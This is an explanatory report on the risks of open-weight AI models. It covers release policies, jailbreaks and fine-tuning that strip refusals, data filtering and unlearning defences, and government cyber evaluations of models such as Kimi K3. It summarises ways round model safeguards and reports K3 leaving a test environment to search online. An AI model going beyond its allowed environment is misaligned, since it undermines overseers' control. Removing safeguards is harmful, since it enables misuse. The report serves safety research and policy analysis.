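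Something like the five steps may already have happened in cybersecurity. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyberattack in February 2026, and by June GLM-5.2 was about level with a proprietary model from February on AISI's narrow cyber tasks. The comparison is rough, because AISI doesn't apply OpenAI's threshold and GLM-5.2 did less well on the cyber ranges. But if open models are now near High, OpenAI could make the marginal argument for a new release more easily than in 2025, though the absolute argument would be much harder.

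### Whether others have used the test

Wallace and colleagues offered their method as guidance for other developers of open models, but it is hard to copy. OpenAI used its most effective reinforcement learning methods and had staff who knew how to apply them, and a smaller developer may lack both. The test also deliberately produces a more dangerous model, which the developer then has to keep secure.

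Other tests are narrower. AISI didn't retrain DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, so AISI's results show the model's existing cyber skills but not what further training could add. Testing a model without its filters, as DeepSeek does, has the same limitation.

#### Meta's policy on open release

Meta made its name in AI with Llama, a family of open-weight models. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, reported that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had begun to cite the risks of very advanced AI as a reason for caution about open-sourcing models. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a hosted product only. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* calls it Meta's first AI model without open weights and suggests a commercial motive, since Meta's spending on AI has to start paying for itself. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr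 Wang, said the company planned to open future versions.

Meta announced a revised scaling policy on the same day, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The policy itself, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. For each, it describes catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them. Meta rates a model by how much it could contribute to those scenarios:

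- **Moderate or lower:** the model could not substantially contribute to any of them, across plausible ways of deploying it. Meta may release it.
- **High:** deploying the model could substantially contribute to at least one. Meta may deploy it only with safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate.
- **Critical:** continued development could itself contribute substantially, or deployment could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta can't mitigate that risk in the planned deployment. Limits then apply to development as well.

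The policy treats open release as one of several kinds of deployment. Meta usually assigns the rating by testing a version without safety measures, and says its tests account for how the model's abilities might be enhanced. These rules encourage tests like malicious fine-tuning, though a company can satisfy them with much less effort than OpenAI made. The requirement to reduce a High model's risk should be especially hard to meet in an open release, because the safeguards would have to survive retraining by whoever downloads the model.

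Meta's policy also deals with part of the ratchet problem. It covers an outcome only if people could not achieve it with existing tools and no access to general-purpose AI. Some of its cyber scenarios compare the cost or time of an attack with what would be possible without frontier AI. Earlier open models don't raise these baselines, so five small steps would eventually count as a large one. The word "uniquely" in the definition of Critical is a weak point, because a model no longer enables an attack uniquely once a competitor's model can do the same. Such a model could still be rated High, and Meta would then have to reduce the risk before deploying it.

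#### From Muse Spark to Muse Spark Open

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes the tests and reasoning behind the April release. Meta found elevated chemical and biological risk and added safeguards before launch, according to PulseAugur's *Meta AI releases Muse Spark safety report*, a machine-written summary. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version in which several agents reason in parallel. It rates that version's risk moderate or lower "when deployed within Meta AI", with the safeguards carried over from Muse Spark, so the rating doesn't automatically apply to a copy on someone else's computer.

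Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model of 30 billion weights that it had compressed to run on a home computer. Zuckerberg argued in an essay, quoted in Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), that American open models should be the best in the world. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta had assessed the model under its own standards for open-weight models, but gives no results. The model's small size is somewhat reassuring, though less than it may seem, because Meta trained it on the outputs of a much larger model.

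The more important release came on 15 October, when Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark itself. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that the model has 816 billion weights, 42 billion of them active at a time, and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta calls it the most powerful open-weight model any American company has released.

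Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people can modify open-weight models. Meta also said the model had met release criteria derived from its scaling framework. The gpt-oss study gives reason to doubt how much the extra training will achieve, since OpenAI removed nearly all of its own model's refusals with one more stage of reinforcement learning. Testing Muse Spark Open after retraining it for biology or cyberattack would measure the risk better.

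Mint and CNA report no such result, so it's unclear whether Meta ran that test. The April policy calls for promptly updating a model's safety report when a change, such as moving from closed to open release, materially alters the earlier risk assessment. Meta could use that update to publish the scores from before and after retraining, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

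## Safeguards meant to survive publication of the weights

Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training, which has to withstand both jailbreaks and retraining. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, while retraining changes the weights so that the model stops refusing.

### How well refusals hold today

DeepSeek V4-Pro refused every openly harmful request about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism when FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested it. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that three methods of getting around these refusals had success rates between 98% and 100% in every field. None of the methods required machine learning expertise or more than about two and a half hours of work.

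The quickest jailbreak took 15 minutes, because someone had already posted it on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro unchanged. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

FAR.AI ran the test on DeepSeek's own hosted service, where a filter could have stopped a bypass that was already public. DeepSeek can still add a filter to that service, but not to the copies people have downloaded.

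In an April 2026 evaluation, independent researchers from Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University and other institutions found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 had weak refusals even without a jailbreak. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that K2.5 had similar dual-use capabilities (those with both good and harmful uses) to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but refused significantly fewer requests related to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The researchers also retrained the model to demonstrate the risk, using less than $500 of computing. For gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars, though that budget was meant to cover adding skills as well as removing refusals.

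DeepSeek's earlier models were also weak against jailbreaks. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three DeepSeek models. With common jailbreaks, the most secure one, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models, according to UDN's *美國政府發布報告 指DeepSeek存在多重缺陷與風險*. The American models in the evaluation included the open-weight gpt-oss, so the gap may have depended more on how much each developer worked on refusals than on whether it published the weights.

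Z.ai's GLM-5.2 shows that an open-weight model can do better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model on 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed. However, GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop exploits without saying why. Its cyber refusals therefore seem to depend largely on the stated purpose, which an attacker can leave out. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

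CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because anyone who runs the model on their own machines can remove its refusals. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (July 2026) reports that open models modified in this way had almost no guardrails when tested with terrorism-related requests.

### Training refusals to resist retraining

Better refusals don't help much if a few hours of retraining can remove them. Researchers have therefore tried to make refusals harder to remove. Often, the developer simulates hostile retraining while training the model and adjusts the weights so that the model would still refuse afterwards.

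In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They set this limit because a badly damaged model may comply with every request and still be useless to an attacker. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were.

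All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Even retraining on harmless material made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, so ordinary users can weaken the safeguards by accident.

Of the five defended models, the one trained with the TAR method did best, but its worst score was only 0.12 lower than that of the same model without a defence. The training had also reduced its general ability before any attack, with its MMLU-Pro score falling from about 0.45 to 0.18. Eight percentage points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Few developers would accept such a large loss of ability for so small a gain. Two other defences, which Hossain and colleagues applied themselves, cut the MMLU-Pro scores of Llama models to between 0.07 and 0.09 and still failed to stop the attacks.

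The defences did help against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps of retraining and only 2% harmful data. A step is one update of the weights on a small batch of text. After tuning, one defence lowered the harmfulness score of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. That could protect a business that retrains a model on its own documents without checking them carefully, but someone trying to remove the refusals would keep training past 64 steps.

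Developers of these defences often report much better results than outside testers find. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) found that developers commonly claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while outside testers find that the best methods last several hundred training steps. This may be partly because developers train the model against a narrow class of attacks for each defence, and outside testers try others.

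Most of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion weights or fewer. Hossain and colleagues also ran a few attacks on undefended models with 32 and 70 billion weights and found them about as easy to tamper with as the smaller ones. None of these studies has shown that a hardened refusal lasts in a frontier-scale model.

### Removing knowledge after training

A model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious may still contain that knowledge. Developers use unlearning to try to remove such knowledge from a finished model. In one widely used method, RMU, they retrain the model so that text on a dangerous topic scrambles its internal activity, while other text produces the same activity as before. The model then answers questions on that topic poorly.

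Knowledge targeted by unlearning usually comes back within dozens of steps of retraining by an attacker. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger in which retraining recovered more than 88% of the supposedly removed knowledge.

The clearest sign that unlearning hides knowledge rather than removing it comes from retraining on harmless text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied circuit breaking, a method similar to RMU, to a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, then retrained the model on unrelated Wikipedia articles. The protection quickly stopped working. Those articles could hardly have taught the model specialist virology, so it must have kept that knowledge.

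### Leaving the knowledge out

In their main experiment, O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and from AISI, filtered dangerous material out of the training data. Their filter had two stages. The first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from texts on dangerous biology. In the second, a small language model checked whether each flagged document really belonged to the topic. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

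O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology without multiple-choice options, and their scores on unrelated tests did not fall. When retrained on 305 million tokens of specialist biology text over 10,000 steps, they resisted relearning the material more than ten times as well as models protected by circuit breaking. Retraining on harmless text did not restore the missing knowledge.

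Training for 10,000 steps takes little time or money. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed price of $3 per processor per hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands, but they think attackers may struggle to find good text to train on. The research dataset they used, together with related datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker would probably spend less, since they wouldn't need the tests. But a novice may not know which texts matter, so the need for data should stop some people who could afford the computing.

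Filtering can't protect against someone who has the missing data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, from October 2026, studied models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. It compared how well a filtered model of 3 billion weights and an unfiltered one predicted laboratory measurements of viral proteins. The filtered model's predictions were clearly worse, with a correlation 0.116 lower. Retraining the filtered model on the withheld data closed the gap.

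#### Filtering word by word

Removing whole documents is crude, because a harmless article can contain a dangerous paragraph and a flagged one may be mostly useful. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to be dangerous, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology.

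Removing tokens left the largest model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with one-thirtieth of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost a little ability in biology.

An attacker needed 13 times as much text to restore one model's medical ability as to restore that of a model treated with RMU. For a model trained without whole medical documents, the factor was only 1.5, far below the more than tenfold advantage over circuit breaking that O'Brien and colleagues found. How well document filtering works evidently depends a lot on the topic, the filter and how researchers measure recovery.

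Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can still learn to refuse questions about a topic that was filtered out of its training data. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it didn't become noticeably more likely to refuse other questions. The document-filtered model refused harmless questions nearly as often as medical ones. A developer could therefore combine token filtering with ordinary refusal training.

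#### Training against the removed text

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used some of the removed documents to make a model worse at predicting medical text, taking one such training step after every 50 ordinary ones. They compared this with other methods in models of up to about a billion weights. The table gives results for the largest. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so an increase is undesirable.

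| Method | Medical text needed to match the unfiltered model | Change in loss on general text | Change in loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens | −0.02 | +0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens | +0.06 | +1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million tokens | +0.06 | +1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens | +0.01 | +0.59 |

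Restoring the targeted knowledge took about 20 times as much retraining when it had been suppressed during training as when the data had only been filtered. Suppression did little harm to performance on general text but more to performance on biology, as every method did, because biology overlaps with medicine.

But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text the model was first trained on, and less than 1% of what O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack. The two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until the filtered model predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues tested specific knowledge. A model with a billion weights also learns little medicine even without filtering, so a filtered version has less to catch up on. We can't tell from either figure how much training it would take to undo filtering in a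 much larger model.

The advantage of suppression also shrank when Glarou and Jaggi extended the attack. By the end, the suppressed model answered medical questions no worse than the token-filtered model, though still worse than the model with document filtering alone.

#### Knowledge in removable parts

Filtering training data withholds dangerous knowledge from everyone, including vaccine researchers. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to store such knowledge where a developer could remove it later. They added small modules to a model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. During training, virology text always updated the virology module but only sometimes updated the rest of the model. Deleting that module removed most of the model's virology knowledge.

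Roland and colleagues tested models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, in which sensitive knowledge could be deleted by removing modules. Restoring the deleted knowledge was about as hard as teaching it to a model trained on filtered data, and harder than restoring it after unlearning. One training run produced five versions of a model for about a fifth of the cost of training five filtered models separately. A developer could keep the full version on its own servers for vetted users and publish the weights without the sensitive modules.

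The simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens of text, and Roland and colleagues expect someone with more data or computing power to recover part of the knowledge. Their result doesn't show that the modules would withstand an attack like the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a similar method, which confines biology knowledge from Wikipedia to a designated set of weights. The method removed that knowledge more effectively than filtering did when some of the training articles were mislabeled. This tolerance for labeling errors should help at larger scale, because no filter will label billions of documents without errors.

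### From small models to the frontier

The largest language model in these filtering experiments had 6.9 billion weights, while Muse Spark Open has 816 billion. O'Brien and colleagues also stopped training early for lack of money, so their models were weaker than other open models of the same size.

Encouragingly, some safeguards had a greater effect in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering set back medical ability more as models grew. Glarou and Jaggi found that suppression tripled the retraining needed in their smallest model and multiplied it by 20 in their largest. Roland and colleagues found the same trend when they deleted a module. But these trends come from models far below frontier size, and most concern medicine or other stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

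Larger models also learn more from each example, so a few dangerous documents that slip past the filter may be enough to teach them. An attacker also needs less text relative to the original training. In Rathi and Radford's tests, the amount of text needed to restore medical ability, as a share of the original training, fell as the models grew, but more slowly after filtering than after RMU.

OpenAI's gpt-oss is the closest thing to a frontier-scale test of data filtering. OpenAI filtered the model's biology data, but it performed about as well as o4-mini in biology, and Casper and colleagues cite it as a case of ineffective filtering. They suspect that results depend heavily on how a developer builds the filter. Developers rarely disclose how much data they removed, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filtered too little or filtering works less well in larger models.

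A bad filter is also expensive to fix. The developer may discover the problem only at the end of a long training run, and would then have to filter the data again and retrain from the beginning.

### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Knowledge of how to alter a particular virus comes from a small number of specialist texts. A developer can remove those texts from the training data and still have a model that writes well, programs and answers school biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works best for such precise knowledge. It seems to do little to stop a model from producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests, because a model can pick up those tendencies from all sorts of text.

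Hacking depends on skills that are spread throughout the training data. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to read the code, work out how it handles unexpected input, run the program and correct its own mistakes. Software engineers do the same to fix bugs. A developer could remove tutorials on writing exploits, but the model would still learn most of what it needs from ordinary code and documentation. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security among the closely linked abilities for which filtering training data remains an open question.

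Roland and colleagues filled their experiment's cybersecurity module with academic papers on the subject and kept general code in the main part of the model. Deleting the module therefore removed knowledge of the security literature, but the experiment didn't test whether the model could still find and exploit flaws. A filter strict enough to prevent a model from doing that would probably have to remove a lot of ordinary programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

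Developers could filter some of the most specialised cyberattack techniques out of the training data, which might slow weaker attackers. But further training on coding tasks would probably restore much of the model's skill at cyberattacks, even if none of those tasks involved an attack. Filtering therefore looks much more promising against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, where open-weight models are already only months behind the frontier.

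Even in biology, useful and dangerous knowledge overlap. A filter that removes papers on how viruses spread between mammals also makes the model less useful to people trying to predict the next pandemic. The broad tests in *Deep Ignorance* showed no loss of unrelated ability, but they excluded virology, so they couldn't measure this effect.

### What a search tool gives back

A model trained on data filtered to remove dangerous information can still use that information if it can look it up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions on dangerous biology and gave the models a paper abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models then did well. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the abstracts, but none of the defences tested, including this one, held when the researchers both supplied the abstracts and retrained the models.

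This matters because people often run open-weight models as tool-using agents with access to the web. A user can also give the model a folder of papers, and no filter on the original training data can prevent that.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search can find the dangerous information, a person could find it without the model. That is a good answer for a single fact but a weaker one for a long project, because a capable agent can read hundreds of papers, compare their methods and explain them to someone who couldn't follow the originals.

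However, their test gave the model exactly the right passage. In a real project, the model would have to know what to search for and recognise a wrong answer. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. A useful experiment would compare a filtered and an unfiltered model on a long research task, with the same search tools. If the filtered model did much worse, filtering would still protect against people who depend on the model for expertise.

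With a hosted model, the company could make use of this weakness by training one filtered model and connecting it to a library of sensitive papers only when a vetted biologist is using it. With published weights, each user decides what the model can read.

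## Kimi K3: weights published four days after a government test

Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as the largest language model in the filtering experiments. Moonshot launched it as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July AISI and CAISI, the British and American government bodies that test AI models, published a joint assessment of K3's cyber skills. Moonshot released the weights four days later, as planned.

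### What Moonshot had disclosed

Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), compares the model with competitors on many coding, office and image tasks. Moonshot concedes that K3 trails Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The post contains no results from dangerous-capability evaluations and no capability threshold. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, it retrained the model as an attacker might. If Moonshot did the same with K3, it didn't report the results at launch.

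One of the limitations Moonshot lists, "excessive proactiveness", does concern safety. Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it hits a small problem or the instructions are ambiguous. Developers who need K3 to stay within firm boundaries should spell them out in its instructions. The warning was apt, because K3 left a test environment in August to look for answers online.

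Moonshot promised more detail on training and evaluations in a technical report, but planned to publish it alongside the weights, too late for anyone who found a reason for concern in it to prevent the release. NVIDIA, which offers K3 on its platform, lists the training data and how Moonshot collected it as undisclosed, based on Moonshot's model card. Outsiders can't tell whether Moonshot filtered out texts on dangerous biology.

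### What the licence restricts

Under Moonshot AI's licence, anyone may use, copy, alter, retrain, distribute and sell K3 free of charge. The main restrictions are commercial. A company that sells direct access to K3 needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to internal use.

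Kimi K2's licence, a year earlier, had added only the naming rule to a standard open-source licence (Willison, 2026). The new hosting rule affects many more companies. According to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, almost every cloud platform that resells models already earns more than the limit.

None of this does much to prevent misuse. Users must obey the law, but the licence doesn't list forbidden uses, and it is unlikely to deter someone who is already planning a crime.

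The hosting rule could still help a little, because K3 is hard to run. The file is 1.56 terabytes, so an attacker would need about 20 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors, which would cost $192 an hour at an assumed $3 per processor. Many attackers would probably find it easier to pay a host. Moonshot could make large hosts filter requests as a condition of the separate agreement, but the licence doesn't commit it to doing so, and smaller hosts don't need an agreement.

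### A test with no power over the release

Government testers had usually assessed Chinese open-weight models after the public could already download them. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July, a month after the model became available. Moonshot offered K3 as a hosted service before releasing the weights, so AISI and CAISI could publish their results while Moonshot could still withhold the weights.

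The K3 assessment took only a week. In Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI*, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 just as quickly, but that indecisive Commerce Department leaders then delayed the results for months. The official cites the K3 assessment as proof that governments can publish such results within days.

However, the institutes had no say in what Moonshot did with the results. Neither is a regulator, and Moonshot is a Chinese company. In the published assessment, they neither asked Moonshot to delay the release nor named a score at which they would object to it. Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026), a countdown page for K3, still listed the release date as 27 July with less than two days to go.

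A month earlier, the US government had forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. It could do this because Anthropic is an American company and ran every copy of the model itself. The government had no comparable power over Moonshot.

The assessment also covered only cyberattacks. Neither the institutes nor Moonshot's launch post reported any results on biological or chemical weapons, so four days before the release, the public had no test results for those risks.

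### What the institutes found

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results from two tests. K3's hosting setup limited the institutes to a selection of their cyber evaluations.

#### Browser exploits

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, covers 41 recent vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Attackers work similarly when they study a new security update to attack people who haven't installed it. The model can reach up to 16 milestones, from triggering the faulty code and crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the target. Its score is the percentage of available milestones it reaches.

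K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institutes found a starker difference at the last milestone, where the US models ran their own code on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks and K3 on none. An attacker who can only crash a browser is still far from controlling it, so K3's failure to run its own code is a better indicator of the danger than its 32.2% score. With only 41 tasks, though, K3's true success rate on similar flaws could be as high as 9%.

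The gap also depends on which US models K3 is compared with. In its earlier report on GLM-5.2, CAISI gave scores on the same test of 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. K3's score would be only 6 to 9 points below the first two. The comparison is rough, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the earlier report and 24.4% in the later one, but it suggests that K3 is far behind the best models and much closer to the next group.

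#### The simulated company network

K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 and the leading US models 28.5. K3 took over the whole network in one of ten runs. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone tells it to and gives it initial access to the network.

The average understates the gap because the later steps are harder, requiring longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes an attack chain that starts with reconnaissance and attacks on web applications, then moves on to stolen credentials and other machines. The model must then work out how unfamiliar programs function and compromise the system that builds the company's software before it can take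 the data.

One complete run also raises a ten-run average considerably. K3's ten runs total about 170 steps, 32 of them from the finished run, so the other nine averaged about 15. In April, the unfinished runs of Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the chain, averaged about 18. K3's unfinished runs therefore typically ended only slightly earlier.

#### Safeguards on one side of the comparison

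K3's safeguards didn't stop it from developing exploits or attacking the simulated network. The institutes tested the US models with their service-level safeguards switched off to compare the most that each model can do, but customers get those models with the safeguards on.

The scores are therefore misleading for an attacker choosing a model. A criminal without a jailbreak or approved access may well get further with K3 than with a US model that scored twice as high. Moonshot ran into the US models' safeguards while preparing its launch, even though it was only comparing coding skills. GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguard intervened on 10% of the tasks in one of Moonshot's coding tests, and Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model on 35% of the tasks in another test, which covered long software projects.

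OpenAI's scaling policy would probably have made it hard for the company to publish the weights of a model like K3. AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable on narrow cyber tasks to GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had treated as High as a precaution, and K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both of the institutes' tests. If OpenAI had taken the same precaution with K3, it would have needed safeguards against misuse before release, and hardly any of those still work once the weights are public.

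#### A second opinion, and a possible explanation

The security company Irregular, which had supplied the misconfigured tests behind Anthropic's incidents, ran K3 on its own machines after the weights came out. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similar results. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on it at the end of 2025, and proprietary models began to solve it in early 2026. On Irregular's hardest tests, which involve open-ended research on real software, K3 made progress but solved nothing. Irregular thinks K3 has the basic security knowledge and falls short mainly in reliably completing long operations.

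The Decoder suggests one reason K3 did so much worse at exploits than at general tasks. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Fable 5, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced cyber requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have had few examples of that work to learn from. If that is right, filters on a hosted service also slow the progress of open models trained on its outputs. But this explanation is speculative and relies on an unproven accusation. The timing also makes it less likely. Fable 5 was public for a total of about 18 days before K3's launch, which is very little time to influence a model of this size, though Moonshot could have used older Claude models as well. Moonshot may also have put less effort into training K3 to write exploits.

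### How AISI measures the frontier lag

AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months in cyber skills comes from a July 2026 study that it published before testing K3. AISI gave each model 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and only eight require an expert with ten or more years in the field. AISI then matched each open-weight model to the older proprietary model with the most similar success rate and counted the months between their release dates.

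According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, GLM-5.2 most closely matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier, and did so at every level of difficulty. On the cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 did only about as well as Opus 4.5, which was almost 7 months older. On one range, The Last Ones, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. These two release gaps are essentially the 4 and 7 months in AISI's estimate.

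DeepSeek V4-Pro fits the estimate less well. It roughly matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, a lag of 5 months. But on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and wasn't at the frontier in cyber skills, so V4-Pro must have been more than 7 months behind the frontier on that test. The headline figure is therefore an estimate for the best open model.

In 2025, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. The lag seems to have shrunk since then on narrow tasks, but the lag of almost 7 months on the ranges is within the 2025 span. The 2025 figures also come from internal tests, so outsiders can't check them.

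The method is also coarse, because it can only match an open model to a proprietary model that exists. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months apart. An open model that falls slightly short of Opus 4.6 may match Opus 4.5 instead, so a difference of a few tasks can add more than two months to its measured lag.

A lag measured in months also doesn't reflect price. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could run V4-Pro about 45 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2's relative price advantage was smaller on long attacks, where it cost about $46 per run compared with $85 for either version of Opus. These are the developers' advertised prices, but AISI used other providers for the open models, so the real costs may differ. An attacker can use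 cheap retries to make up for some unreliability, but not to complete a task that the model can't do at all.

### Why CAISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro eight months behind

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4-Pro in April and estimated that it trailed the frontier by about 8 months, not 5. Most of the difference comes from what CAISI measured. It used nine sets of tasks from five equally weighted fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

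To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing, where an examiner has to estimate how able the students are and how hard the questions are at the same time. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4-Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4-Pro's overall ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about 8 months earlier.

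DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a lag of only about 2 months. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems, which has become too easy to separate the strongest models. V4-Pro scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another language, and 46% to 79% on a set of abstract puzzles.

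CAISI keeps PortBench private, and outsiders have had little access to the puzzles, so DeepSeek could hardly have trained on either. But secrecy can't fully explain why V4-Pro fell behind, because it also did badly on a public set of hacking challenges, scoring an estimated 32% compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. The tests on which it fell behind were mostly just harder. CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China, so it is reassuring that CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results.

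The same thing happened with GLM-5.2. Z.ai rated its coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. A developer's own figures are evidently a poor basis for estimating the lag.

| Open-weight model | Tests | Closest proprietary model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, cyber ranges | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
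| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all fields | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI, all fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

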